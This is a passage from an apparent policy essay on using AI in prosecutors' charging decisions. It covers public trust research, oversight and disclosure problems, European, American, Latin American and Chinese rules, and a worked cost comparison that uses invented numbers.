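A safer rule would let the software drop or divert shoplifting cases on its own but require a prosecutor to approve every charge. Shopkeepers would be harmed when it wrongly dropped or diverted a case, so they should be able to ask for a review, as victims in England can for certain decisions. The prosecutor would still need a way to learn about threats against a suspect that are not in the file. The simplest way is to have someone ask each suspect in private whether anybody made them do it. Asking all 10,000 suspects, at ten minutes each, would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's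 work for one full-time employee.

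## Public trust in prosecutions that use AI

Prosecutors rely on public trust in almost every case because they did not see the crime and have to work from what other people tell them. A frightened suspect will tell an official about the man who threatened her only if she thinks it is safe. Victims have to report crimes, witnesses have to come to court, and jurors have to believe what they hear. Defendants have to accept the result well enough to obey the law afterwards. If a city's residents came to think that a computer decides whom to charge, and some victims of domestic violence stopped calling the police, prosecutors would lose cases however good the computer was.

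The public may trust a prosecutor's office more or less than it deserves. Suppose one office tests its AI software every month and has prosecutors decide each case before they see the AI's proposal, while another has a lawyer approve sixty charges an hour. If both announce that a human makes every decision, people might well trust them equally. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) describes trust as calibrated when it matches what AI can reliably do. By that standard, people would trust the second office too much, and a scandal that lowered their trust would bring it closer to what the office deserves.

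### How people judge a decision that goes against them

According to procedural justice theory, people judge a legal process largely by how it treats them. They want a chance to tell their side, respect from officials and a neutral decision. Those who feel they got these things are more willing to accept an unwelcome result. Research in legal psychology also suggests that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair.

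Suspects already have little chance to be heard in a charging decision, because the prosecutor works from the police file and usually never meets them. Replacing the prosecutor with software would hardly reduce that chance. But a victim who learns that software dropped her case, and that nobody in the prosecutor's office read her statement, could reasonably feel unheard. This reasoning suggests that replacement would reduce trust more among victims than among suspects, but nobody appears to have tested this.

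### Experiments with robot judges

The best-known experiments are about judges. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) gave 1,710 people, chosen to resemble the US population, a short story about a man who wanted a refund for a camera, bail on a drug charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was reached. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. A second experiment repeated the bail story with 5,086 people. The table shows how much each change moved the average rating.

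| Change in the story | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The reasoning is easy to follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

Readers rated the human judge clearly but only modestly higher than the algorithm. In the second experiment, the gap was about a third of a standard deviation, estimated from the published margins of error. At that size, a randomly chosen reader of the human version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm version a little under 60% of the time.

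A robot judge that held a hearing and reasoned in a way people could follow scored about as well as a human judge who did neither. The comparison is uneven for courts, where human judges can hold hearings too. It fits charging decisions better, because human prosecutors seldom give suspects a hearing or reasons.

Beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness accounted for more than half of the gap. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and beliefs about whether John had a chance to speak accounted for only 2%. If this is right, people might accept AI judges once they saw proof that AI was more accurate. But the breakdown depends on assumptions that Chen and colleagues say nobody can verify. Proof of greater accuracy would also be hard to produce for discretionary decisions, because they often have no agreed right answer.

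In *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) kept a human judge in every story and varied how much the judge relied on AI. They recruited 1,800 Americans, a third each Black, Hispanic and white. Half read about bail and half about sentencing.

| Average score | Judge alone | Judge who also uses AI | Judge who relies fully on AI |
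|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural justice (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Legitimacy (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| Positive minus negative words chosen | 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.4 |

The differences in the first two rows are small, but most of the questions behind those scores were about judges in general, so the scores probably understate participants' reactions. When participants picked words such as "honesty" or "biased" to describe what they had read, the judge who relied fully on AI did far worse.

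The participants in these studies were all reading about somebody else. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied 329 German students waiting to hear which topic they would get in a university course. Some were told that their lecturer had assigned the topics and others that an AI had, although the process was identical. This made no difference to how fair they thought the process was, but whether they liked their topic did. A criminal charge is very different from a seminar topic, but a defendant may also care much more about being charged than about whether a person or an AI made the decision.

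Surveys show more general reluctance. In a 2018 Pew survey described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), 56% of Americans found it unacceptable to use an algorithm to assess the risk posed by people up for parole, and 42% found it acceptable. In a national survey cited in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026), Germans assessed 71 possible uses of AI and rated deciding legal cases as high-risk and of limited benefit. People answering such questions usually have no particular system in mind, and the Pew survey predates ChatGPT.

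### From judges to prosecutors

No published experiment appears to have compared human and AI prosecutors. In both criminal stories about John Smith, a prosecutor had charged him before the algorithm was involved, so participants rated a robot judge in a system where a person still chose the charge.

It is hard to say how a robot prosecutor would affect public trust. Defendants see the prosecutor as an opponent and don't expect the neutrality they expect from a judge, so there may be less trust to lose. Some might prefer software because it has no career to advance. Others might resent being accused by a machine that their opponent bought and configured. A juror who learned that software had chosen the charge might doubt a sound case, or might assume that the computer must be right, which would be worse for an innocent defendant.

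Research on policing is a little closer to prosecution. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked people about predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Participants rated fully automated decisions as the least fair, but they also rated human decisions lower in policing than in the other two settings. People may therefore find a human prosecutor less reassuring than a human judge.

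The judge experiments also leave out everyone who is disappointed when a case is dropped. A useful experiment on prosecutors would vary whether a human or an AI made the decision and whether the suspect was charged. Participants would imagine themselves as the victim, a witness, the defendant or a juror, then say whether they would report a crime or testify next time. A prosecutor's office would learn more from those answers than from another fairness rating.

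### People who distrust the officials they have

Fine and colleagues quote Pew figures showing that 84% of Black adults in the United States think courts and law enforcement treat Black people less fairly than white people. Someone who expects prejudice from a human prosecutor has a good reason to consider an AI one. Esch and colleagues cite research by Miller and Keiser suggesting that people may see automated decisions as fairer when their own group is not represented among the officials who would otherwise decide. In a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng, participants generally preferred human judges, but racial and ethnic minorities were more willing than the majority to approve of AI judges.

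According to its summary, the experiment by Fine and colleagues found greater trust in AI-assisted decisions among Black participants, but the detailed results offer less support for this claim. Black participants gave judges slightly higher ratings overall, whether or not the judge used AI. The effect of AI on legitimacy and on the choice of words did not differ significantly by race, and the pattern for procedural justice differed between bail and sentencing.

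People who have broken a rule may prefer to be judged by a machine. In *Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025), participants played a game in which they could contribute to a common fund and be punished for breaking the rules. Rule-breakers preferred an algorithm when their violation was serious and they didn't know how harsh the penalty would be. Participants generally saw human and algorithmic punishments as equally fair, but they thought a human who chose a lighter penalty was fairer. A suspect who hopes for mercy might therefore still prefer a human.

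On this evidence, distrust of officials weakens people's attachment to human decisions, but most of those who feel it still don't prefer a machine.

### Whether people value the human's presence or influence

Prosecution services often promise to keep a human in the loop, partly to reassure the public. This seems to work even when the human does very little. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants. Adding a human who reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say removed the fairness gap between human and AI judging, even when the review was minimal. An earlier summary of the research, published by the Tinbergen Institute under the same title (2025), explains that some participants read about a thorough review and others about a brief one.

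The effect was complete among white and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. One possible reason is that people who doubt an official would protect them are less reassured to hear that one has checked the result, but the experiments do not establish this.

The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate. If a one-minute review earns as much public trust as a 35-minute one, a manager in a prosecutor's office who cares mainly about trust has no reason to pay for the longer one. Keeping a human in the loop therefore probably does secure public trust, but that trust may be undeserved.

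People seem to notice when they are told that the human contributed nothing. In an experiment by Fine and colleagues, participants thought much less of a human judge who relied fully on AI than of one who used AI alongside his own expertise. An office that tells the public "a prosecutor approves every charge" will probably get the benefit of the doubt, but it would get less if it added that the prosecutor almost never changes a charge.

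### Admitting the use of AI and getting caught

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, found in 13 experiments that people trusted those who disclosed using AI less than those who did not. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor graded with AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Adding that a human had reviewed the AI's work didn't help. But trust fell further when somebody else revealed the use of AI than when people disclosed it themselves.

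None of these experiments involved prosecutors, and people may expect more openness from a public official than from a designer. But if the pattern holds for prosecutors, it gives their offices a bad incentive. Suppose disclosure lowers trust in an office by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 25. Secrecy then lowers trust less on average than disclosure if the chance of exposure is below 40%. Secrecy is therefore risky for briefs, which defence lawyers check, as they did in Nevada County, but much safer for internal memoranda. An office that thought only of its reputation would hide its use of AI where outsiders are least able to catch mistakes, which is a good reason not to let offices decide whether to disclose it.

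Sometimes prosecutors don't know what there is to disclose. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* reports that Draft One, an AI tool that writes police reports, placed an officer at a crime scene where the officer had never been. The prosecutor's office that learned of this stopped accepting police narratives written with AI. It feared what would happen if an officer repeated such an error under oath. A defence lawyer could then ask the jury what else the officer had signed without reading. Some police departments cannot tell which of their reports AI drafted, because officers pasted the text in without saying so.

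How a prosecutor's office discloses its use of AI may also affect trust. Prajod and Cools (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, tested different notices about AI in news articles and found that not all of them reduced trust. About two thirds of the 40 readers preferred a detailed notice, and most of those who preferred a single line wanted to be able to ask for more detail. The sample was very small, and the stakes are higher in a prosecution than in a news story. Still, in a letter to a victim, an office could explain in one sentence what the software did and tell her where to find the details.

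The letter should also explain the decision itself. Vardsveen's *Elevating Trust in Prosecutors* argues that prosecutors would gain legitimacy by letting the public see how they make charging decisions. Henning and Langenbach's *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* found that giving reasons made public decisions seem fairer. But a language model can write convincing reasons for a bad decision as easily as for a good one, so reasons can win trust that the decision doesn't deserve. A victim is better protected if the letter names the missing evidence, because she may know that it exists.

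No experiment seems to have tested what happens when people trust a human reviewer and then learn that she only signed what the software produced. The extra penalty for exposure suggests that the office would end up worse off than if it had disclosed its use of software from the start. Exposure would also raise doubts about old cases. If a court hearing showed that a prosecutor had approved 5,000 charges in a year and opened the evidence in 200 of them, lawyers for all 5,000 defendants would have reason to ask whether she had opened the evidence in their client's case.

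A British experiment suggests that early approval of AI can be fragile. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, described to participants AI that handled tax, welfare or the assessment of bail risk. When the description stressed efficiency, participants trusted the government more but felt they had less control. When it stressed that officials could not understand the system, that they could not easily stop using it, or that people had no good way to challenge it, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. A prosecutor's office that advertises the hours AI has saved may therefore gain trust at first but lose it once a wrongful charge makes the news.

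### Who answers for a mistake in Shanghai

The few recorded reactions to Shanghai's AI prosecutor came from inside the profession. A prosecutor in Guangzhou, speaking anonymously, accepted that 97% accuracy might be high for technology but said a mistake would always be possible. "Who will take responsibility when it happens?" the prosecutor asked, according to The Korea Times, naming prosecutors, the machine and the algorithm's designer as candidates.

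Holding the machine, its designer or the prosecutor responsible is unlikely to satisfy a person wrongly charged. The machine can't be punished or apologise, the designer never saw the case, and the prosecutor may have had no real say in it. Prosecutors could still be held responsible, but they would be blamed for a decision they didn't make, and experienced lawyers might refuse to work on those terms. The Guangzhou prosecutor also said that most colleagues did not want computer scientists "meddling" in legal judgments. Prosecutors who distrust a system may ignore it even when it is right, so an office needs their trust as well as the public's.

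One anonymous prosecutor cannot represent public opinion in China, and some evidence suggests that people there do not always find human involvement reassuring. During the COVID-19 pandemic, China's health code system used an algorithm to help decide who had to quarantine, and officials could intervene. Researchers asked people to judge quarantine decisions made when they were confident that they posed no risk. Respondents were less likely to call a decision reasonable if officials had taken part than if the software had decided alone, even after the researchers accounted for trust in the government. People may forgive a program for a mistake that they think an official should have caught. If prosecution works the same way, a human who approves a wrongful charge without reading the file could reduce trust in a prosecutor's office more than if no human had been involved.

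## How laws and prosecution services weigh efficiency, fairness and trust

Suppose software would save a prosecutor's office 5,000 hours a year but lead it to charge 20 more people wrongly. The office could weigh the hours saved against the harm, or it could reject any saving that leads to more wrongful charges. Most written rules on charging decisions follow the second approach, although many of them are guidance that nobody enforces.

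### Trade-offs and limits

In a trade-off, enough efficiency can make up for some loss of fairness or trust. The software in this example saves 250 hours for each extra wrongful charge, so it is worth having if 250 hours of prosecutors' work do more good than a wrongful charge does harm. Every office already makes such trade-offs. No office lets a prosecutor spend a week on each shoplifting file, although she would charge fewer people wrongly if she did. The saved hours may also help other people, for example if prosecutors spend them on rape cases that would otherwise wait.

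An office that works with limits first rules out any arrangement that fails a fixed requirement, such as a human decision in every case, then picks the most efficient one left. Supporters of limits point out that the people harmed by a trade-off are seldom the ones who benefit. The 20 people wrongly charged may lose jobs or spend nights in a cell so that other people's cases move faster. Limits also have a practical advantage. Hours are much easier to count than fairness or trust, so an office that tries to add everything up will probably give hours too much weight.

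Limits on AI can be expensive, and whoever sets them has to weigh the costs. A legislature that required a human decision in rape cases but not in speeding cases would be making a trade-off. But it would do so once and in public, while a manager with a backlog would be tempted every month to do without human decisions.

One way to tell whether a rule is a trade-off or a limit is to ask if it would let a machine charge people once the machine made half as many mistakes as prosecutors do. The rule is a trade-off if it would allow this and a limit if it would still forbid it. California's race-blind charging law is also a limit, because offices have to follow it however much time it takes.

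### What European prosecution services allow

Most European prosecutors have hardly faced the choice yet. The Consultative Council of European Prosecutors' *Thematic study of the CCPE on the use of artificial intelligence* (2025) drew on answers from 31 of the 46 countries in the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The United Kingdom was not among them. In most of the 31, prosecutors either did not use AI or were just starting to. Those who did mainly used it for simple tasks such as legal research, transcription, translation and removing names from decisions. Few countries had AI rules specifically for prosecutors, and the study calls this an "under-regulated area".

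Some countries set firm limits on automation. Germany reported that its constitution requires humans to make prosecutorial decisions. Slovenian law lets automated processing contribute to a decision that affects somebody's rights, but a prosecutor has to make the final decision. Both rules appear to allow AI to make recommendations.

Finland's prosecution service goes further and forbids prosecutors to use AI even to draft official decisions. A Finnish prosecutor therefore cannot start from a chatbot's proposed charge. This protects her from anchoring on it but loses much of the time AI might save. She also may not give AI any confidential material, which in practice rules out most case files.

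Elsewhere, prosecution services disagree about how AI should be used. Danish prosecutors may use general AI tools to analyse evidence, plan strategy and predict how a case will end, but not to make decisions more consistent. Latvia is developing a tool for that purpose, starting with petty crimes such as minor theft. France is testing AI predictions of outcomes for common road traffic offences, where prosecutors seldom need to consider the driver's intent. A prosecutor must check each prediction. Latvian prosecutors must tell the court and the defence when they have used AI, but those in Luxembourg, who use Microsoft's Copilot to analyse documents and improve their wording, do not.

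The answers came from the council's own members, and the study did not check what prosecutors do. Respondents saw no threat to fairness or independence because AI was doing only simple tasks. Prosecution services have also given up little under these limits so far, since banning a use of AI makes little difference to a service that has no plans for it. Services will face pressure to relax a ban when it prevents them from saving thousands of hours of work a year. Germany's limit should then hold better than Finland's, because it rests on the constitution, while the Finnish prosecution service can rewrite its own guidance.

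The same council has since worked on a formal opinion on supporting prosecutors to work efficiently. Its working group finalised a draft in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *The Working Group examines draft Opinion on providing support and safeguards* (2026). The opinion covers seven areas of support and extends beyond AI.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, does not ban AI from charging decisions. It bans a few uses, including using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. It labels some other uses as high-risk, which means they are legal but subject to extra duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the high-risk list, though they are not final and courts will ultimately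 decide what the law means. This table applies the draft guidelines to tools that a prosecutor might use.

| Tool | Probably high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes interviews | No |
| Searches evidence and puts events in order | No |
| Judges how reliable the evidence is | Yes |
| Estimates a suspect's risk of reoffending | Yes |
| Applies the law to the facts and proposes a decision | Yes, if the prosecutor counts as a judicial authority |

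The condition in the last row could produce odd results. The Commission says prosecutors generally count as law enforcement, and that whether they are also a judicial authority depends on how independent they are and what they use the system for. It suggests looking at court rulings on European arrest warrants. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice held that German prosecutors could not issue these warrants because ministers might influence their decisions. By that reasoning, software that picks the offence could count as high-risk in a country with independent prosecutors but not in Germany, where suspects may need the protection more.

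The gap is probably narrow. A charging tool that weighs evidence is high-risk in any country, and one that judged the public interest would have to assess the suspect as a person, which might count as profiling. But a program that only matched a description to an offence, as Shanghai's did, could avoid being classed as high-risk.

The European Commission says human involvement has no effect on whether a use belongs on the high-risk list, so a vendor can't avoid the label by adding a human approval step. A vendor can claim an exemption for a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people. Splitting a charging tool into several harmless-looking parts doesn't help either, because the Commission would assess them together if their combined output influences the decision.

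The Act therefore puts AI that recommends decisions to prosecutors in the same category as AI that replaces them. Both must be overseen by people who understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and can override or stop the system. A prosecution office could arguably meet this duty by having trained staff monitor the system as a whole, without anyone deciding each case.

Whether a system counts as high-risk also depends on what its provider intends it for. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because a prosecutor could paste a police report into it. But if an office adopts one for charging decisions, the Act may treat the office as the provider and hold it to the testing and documentation duties that providers have. A small office could take on these duties without realising it.

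None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in this table. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A prosecutor's office that installs a charging tool in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes could therefore use it for more than two and a half years without meeting the requirements.

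### Limits on fully automated decisions

An older EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, already governs how police and prosecutors handle personal data. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A criminal charge clearly has such an effect. But a country can pass a law authorising such decisions if it includes safeguards, with at least a right to human intervention.

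The directive therefore limits prosecutors but not legislatures. A prosecution service that is short of staff can't hand charging over to software, however accurate the software is. A parliament could let software charge speeding drivers if each driver could ask for a human to step in.

The word "solely" seems to allow nominal review, since a prosecutor who approves sixty charges an hour has technically taken part in each one. A 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice makes that argument harder to sustain. The case concerned a German company that calculates credit scores, and a similar rule in the EU's general data protection law. The court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to give a loan. A suspect could argue that a charge is automated in the same way when prosecutors almost always approve what the software proposes.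 No court appears to have applied the ruling to prosecutors, but an office that publishes a 1% override rate would give defence lawyers evidence for that claim.

### Latin American guidance and the word "never"

*Artificial Intelligence in Public Prosecution* (Pizarro Zúñiga, 2026) sets out principles for the Justice Studies Center of the Americas, a research centre in Santiago, Chile. Under these principles, AI may never fully automate or replace decisions that the law assigns to prosecutors, however accurate it is. These decisions include charging, asking for restrictions on a suspect before trial and negotiating alternatives to prosecution. The principles are guidance rather than law, and Pizarro Zúñiga says many prosecutors' offices in the region use AI without any national rules or internal controls.

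The guidance also classes tools as high-risk if they influence charges, dismissals or the order in which prosecutors take cases, or if they produce summaries that a prosecutor could use to build a case. Including summaries seems right because they can leave out important details, although the category would then cover much of what other countries call assistance.

The guidance is less absolute about what to prohibit. It sets a fixed limit by banning uses that replace prosecutors in substantive decisions, but it also requires a trade-off by banning uses that infringe rights more than their aims justify. A workable policy probably needs both tests, because nobody could list every harmful use in advance, and a policy that only weighed harms against benefits could eventually justify any use.

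Pizarro Zúñiga raises a legal problem that people arguing for efficiency usually leave out. Most laws in the region make prosecutors themselves responsible for dismissing complaints, even ones that are simple or too old to pursue. If software dismisses a complaint without a prosecutor really taking part, the dismissal might be invalid. If an office dismissed 4,000 complaints this way and a court later ruled the dismissals invalid, prosecutors would have to reopen them all, some perhaps after the evidence had disappeared.

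Delegation to administrative staff, like delegation to software, threatens this principle. Pizarro Zúñiga acknowledges that staff already make many of these decisions in practice. A supporter of replacement could fairly ask why a clerk may make them if a program may not. Part of the answer is that a supervisor can question a clerk, but an office that has tolerated clerks making these decisions for years will find it awkward to invoke the principle against software.

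### Professional duties in the United States

Wroblewski (2026), in *AI in Criminal Justice*, reports that American prosecutors already rely on AI to manage evidence and support charging decisions. The main rules they must follow are lawyers' ordinary duties. Wallace (2026), in *Hardwiring Justice*, sums these up in the principle that the prosecutor is accountable when AI-assisted work is wrong. He says AI may find patterns and flag inconsistencies, but it may not determine charges, drive declinations without human review or decide what evidence the defence should get. Prosecutors may not use a tool on case material unless it meets federal security standards for criminal justice data.

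This is one commentator's reading, and the formal rules are less specific. The American Bar Association's model rules, which states adapt, forbid prosecutors from pursuing a charge they know lacks probable cause. The rule depends on somebody having read the file. If software filed the charge, there might be no prosecutor who knew it was baseless, and so nobody who had broken the rule. The association's 2024 opinion on generative AI partly fills this gap by telling lawyers to verify what AI produces and to check riskier tasks more carefully. But it lets lawyers decide how much to check, and they may have little time to do it.

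A rule that the prosecutor always remains accountable is easy to satisfy on paper, because an office can put her name on thousands of charges she never read.

### The Council on Criminal Justice's framework

The most detailed American guidance is the Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026), under which agencies apply limits before weighing trade-offs. It comes from a task force led by Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of Texas. An agency starts with six screening questions, including whether a system makes autonomous decisions about liberty without the possibility of substantial human review, and whether it impairs someone's right to contest a decision. If any answer is yes and the agency can't fix the problem, it should not use the system.

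Systems that pass the screen go through a comparison of risk and opportunity:

| | Substantial opportunity | Low opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| **Substantial risk** | Proceed with all safeguards | Generally avoid |
| **Low risk** | Proceed with basic safeguards | Weigh costs and benefits first |

A tool that recommends charges counts as a substantial risk because it influences charging. It would count as a substantial opportunity only if pilots or independent research showed that it improves on current practice. No prosecution service appears to have published such evidence for a current language model, so most offices would have to put the tool in the "generally avoid" category. A successful trial could change that, because this part of the framework trades off risk against opportunity.

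Even ordinary assistance may count as a substantial risk, since the American framework applies that label to any system that processes sensitive personal data. Software that transcribes a rape victim's interview would qualify, although the EU guidelines treat plain transcription as harmless. The American test is probably too broad here. If nearly every tool in a prosecutor's office needs the full set of safeguards, the label won't help the office decide where to be most careful.

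For AI uses with substantial risks, the Council on Criminal Justice recommends a pilot of at least six months, written approval from the head of the agency, independent validation and a full reassessment every year. People affected should be able to find out how AI was used in their case and challenge the result. Under the council's framework, agencies should also compare AI with the best other use of the same money. For an office with poor police files, that might be paying a clerk to check them for missing statements. The framework gives less weight to savings that go to the agency while other people bear the risk.

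Under the Council on Criminal Justice's framework, staff should give a reason when they override the AI but need not give one when they agree with it, which makes agreeing easier. The framework's web version, *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), includes most of the conditions for real review in its definition of meaningful oversight, including time, training and authority, but leaves out the need for reviewers to form their own view before seeing the AI's.

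The framework gives specific advice to police, courts, prisons and community organisations, but not to prosecutors. In September 2026, the task force added worked examples on police reports, public defenders and prisons in the Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026), but none on prosecution. Prosecutors' offices may need advice as much as the other agencies do. Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026) warns that they and other agencies lack the technical expertise to evaluate AI tools rigorously, while vendors sell the tools directly to the people who use them.

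The task force leaves open how criminal justice should prepare for AI that matches or exceeds human performance across most kinds of work, so it is unclear whether the framework would still require human decisions if AI became much better.

### China's rule for courts

In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance saying that AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use its output only as a reference, and they remain responsible for the judgment. The guidance came a year after researchers announced that a program could partly replace prosecutors.

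The guidance covers courts, while prosecutors answer to a separate body, the Supreme People's Procuratorate. The Shanghai tender called the prosecutors' AI applications "auxiliary", which suggests a similar policy for charging. But a tender describes what an office wants to buy and doesn't bar prosecutors from relying on the output.

### Ten thousand referrals under four arrangements

An example with invented numbers shows what these rules might cost. An office receives 10,000 referrals a year, of which 7,000 deserve a charge and 3,000 do not. It could use AI in any of four ways:

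- Under assistance, a prosecutor spends 45 minutes on each case. She wrongly charges 5% of the people who should go free and wrongly drops 4% of the cases that deserve a charge.
- Under replacement, the AI decides alone. Because it leans towards prosecution, it wrongly charges 12% and wrongly drops 3%.
- Under recommendation, prosecutors spend 20 minutes checking each of the AI's proposals and correct half of its errors.
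- Under a decision with veto, prosecutors have time to check only one case in five. They spend 20 minutes on each and correct half of the errors they come across.

| | Hours on cases | Wrongful charges | Wrongly dropped cases | Cases with a person answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | 7,500 | 150 | 280 | 10,000 |
| Recommendation | 3,333 | 180 | 105 | 10,000 |
| Decision with veto | 667 | 324 | 189 | 2,000 |
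| Replacement | 0 | 360 | 210 | 0 |

No arrangement is best in every column, so to rank them the office has to convert hours of work, wrongful charges and wrongly dropped cases into one unit. Suppose it decides that a wrongful charge does as much harm as losing 40 hours of work, and a wrongly dropped case as much as losing 10. Assistance then takes 7,500 hours of work, and its errors add the equivalent of 6,000 hours for wrongful charges and 2,800 for dropped cases, for a total of 16,300. The first row of the next table gives the totals for all four arrangements, and each of the other rows changes one assumption.

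| | Assistance | Recommendation | Decision with veto | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 16,300 | **11,583** | 15,517 | 16,500 |
| Reviewers correct 10% of errors, not half | **16,300** | 18,183 | 16,837 | 16,500 |
| AI wrongly charges 2%, not 12% | 16,300 | 5,583 | 4,717 | **4,500** |
| A wrongful charge costs 10 hours, not 40 | 11,800 | 6,183 | 5,797 | **5,700** |

Recommendation ranks first under the original assumptions but last if reviewers correct only a tenth of the AI's errors, because the office would then spend 3,333 hours on review for very little benefit. With these figures, reviewers have to correct at least 21% of the errors for recommendation to beat assistance. No published evidence shows that any prosecution service knows its own correction rate, so an office that chooses recommendation today is guessing about the most important assumption.

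Replacement scores higher than assistance if the AI becomes much more accurate, or if the office cares less about wrongful charges. These are very different reasons, and readers can't tell from the total which one an office is relying on. A vendor could improve the case for replacement by building a better system or by persuading the office to lower the weight it gives to wrongful charges from 40 to 10.

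The totals so far leave out the value of having a person who can answer for each case. In the third row, replacement beats recommendation by 1,083 hours, or about six and a half minutes per case. If having someone who considered the case and can explain the decision is worth more than that, recommendation is the better choice. Many people would think this worth six and a half minutes in an assault case, though perhaps not for a speeding fine.

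Limits on what AI may decide change the answers. A rule that a human must decide every case, like Germany's, excludes both replacement and AI decisions subject to a human veto in all four rows. The office then chooses between assistance and recommendation, and must still find out whether its reviewers are good at checking the AI's work.

A second possible limit is that AI must not increase wrongful charges above the 150 that prosecutors make under assistance. Under the original assumptions, recommendation exceeds this limit by 30, so only assistance is left. Assistance takes the office 4,167 more hours, or about 139 for each wrongful charge it prevents. The office also wrongly drops 175 more cases, so crime victims bear much of the burden of protecting suspects. That trade-off may be justified, but a prosecution service should know about it before calling the limit a matter of principle.

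### Whether software could drop cases but not bring them

In the table, a wrongful charge counted as four times as bad as a wrongly dropped case. One reason is that the state itself does the harm when it charges the wrong person, and withdrawing the charge later doesn't undo the harm. Prosecutors can often reopen a dropped case if the legal time limit has not passed and the evidence still exists.

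This supports a mixed arrangement like the one suggested earlier for shoplifting, in which the AI can drop cases but a prosecutor approves every charge. With the original numbers, the AI proposes 7,150 charges and drops 2,850 cases. Prosecutors check only the proposed charges, which takes about 2,383 hours, 950 fewer than checking every case. The number of wrongful charges remains 180, but all 210 wrongly dropped cases stay dropped. The total is 11,683, almost the same as for recommendation.

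The mixed arrangement improves if victims can ask for a review. If they do so in 300 of the dropped cases, and prosecutors spend 45 minutes on each and revive 60 that deserved a charge, the total falls to 11,308. That is lower than the total for any of the four arrangements under the original assumptions.

But this works only where wrongly dropping a case does fairly little harm. If the harm is as bad as losing more than about 16 hours of work, recommendation is better again. The harm might well be below that level for a stolen bottle of perfume. It would be far greater for domestic violence, where a dropped case can end in a killing and a victim who lives with her attacker may not dare to ask for a review. The European Court of Human Rights requires states to investigate serious violence effectively, so European countries could not treat such cases as an easy way to save time.

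Existing rules seldom distinguish between bringing cases and dropping them. Germany's requirement covers all prosecutorial decisions, and Pizarro Zúñiga and Wallace both want a human involved in either choice. The Law Enforcement Directive comes closer to making the distinction, because dropping a case has no adverse effect on the suspect. But the file also contains the victim's data, and she could argue that the decision significantly affects her. The American framework's screening question about liberty would probably stop software from charging people on its own, but not from dropping their cases.

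There is a good argument for treating the two decisions alike, because almost nobody outside the office reviews a dropped case. An office that let software drop cases would therefore need to look for mistakes itself rather than wait for complaints. If it read a random 300 of the 2,850 dropped cases, it should find about 22 that deserved a charge, which would suggest roughly 210 overall. Complaints revived only 60 of those 210, so the office would learn that most of the victims it had failed never came forward.
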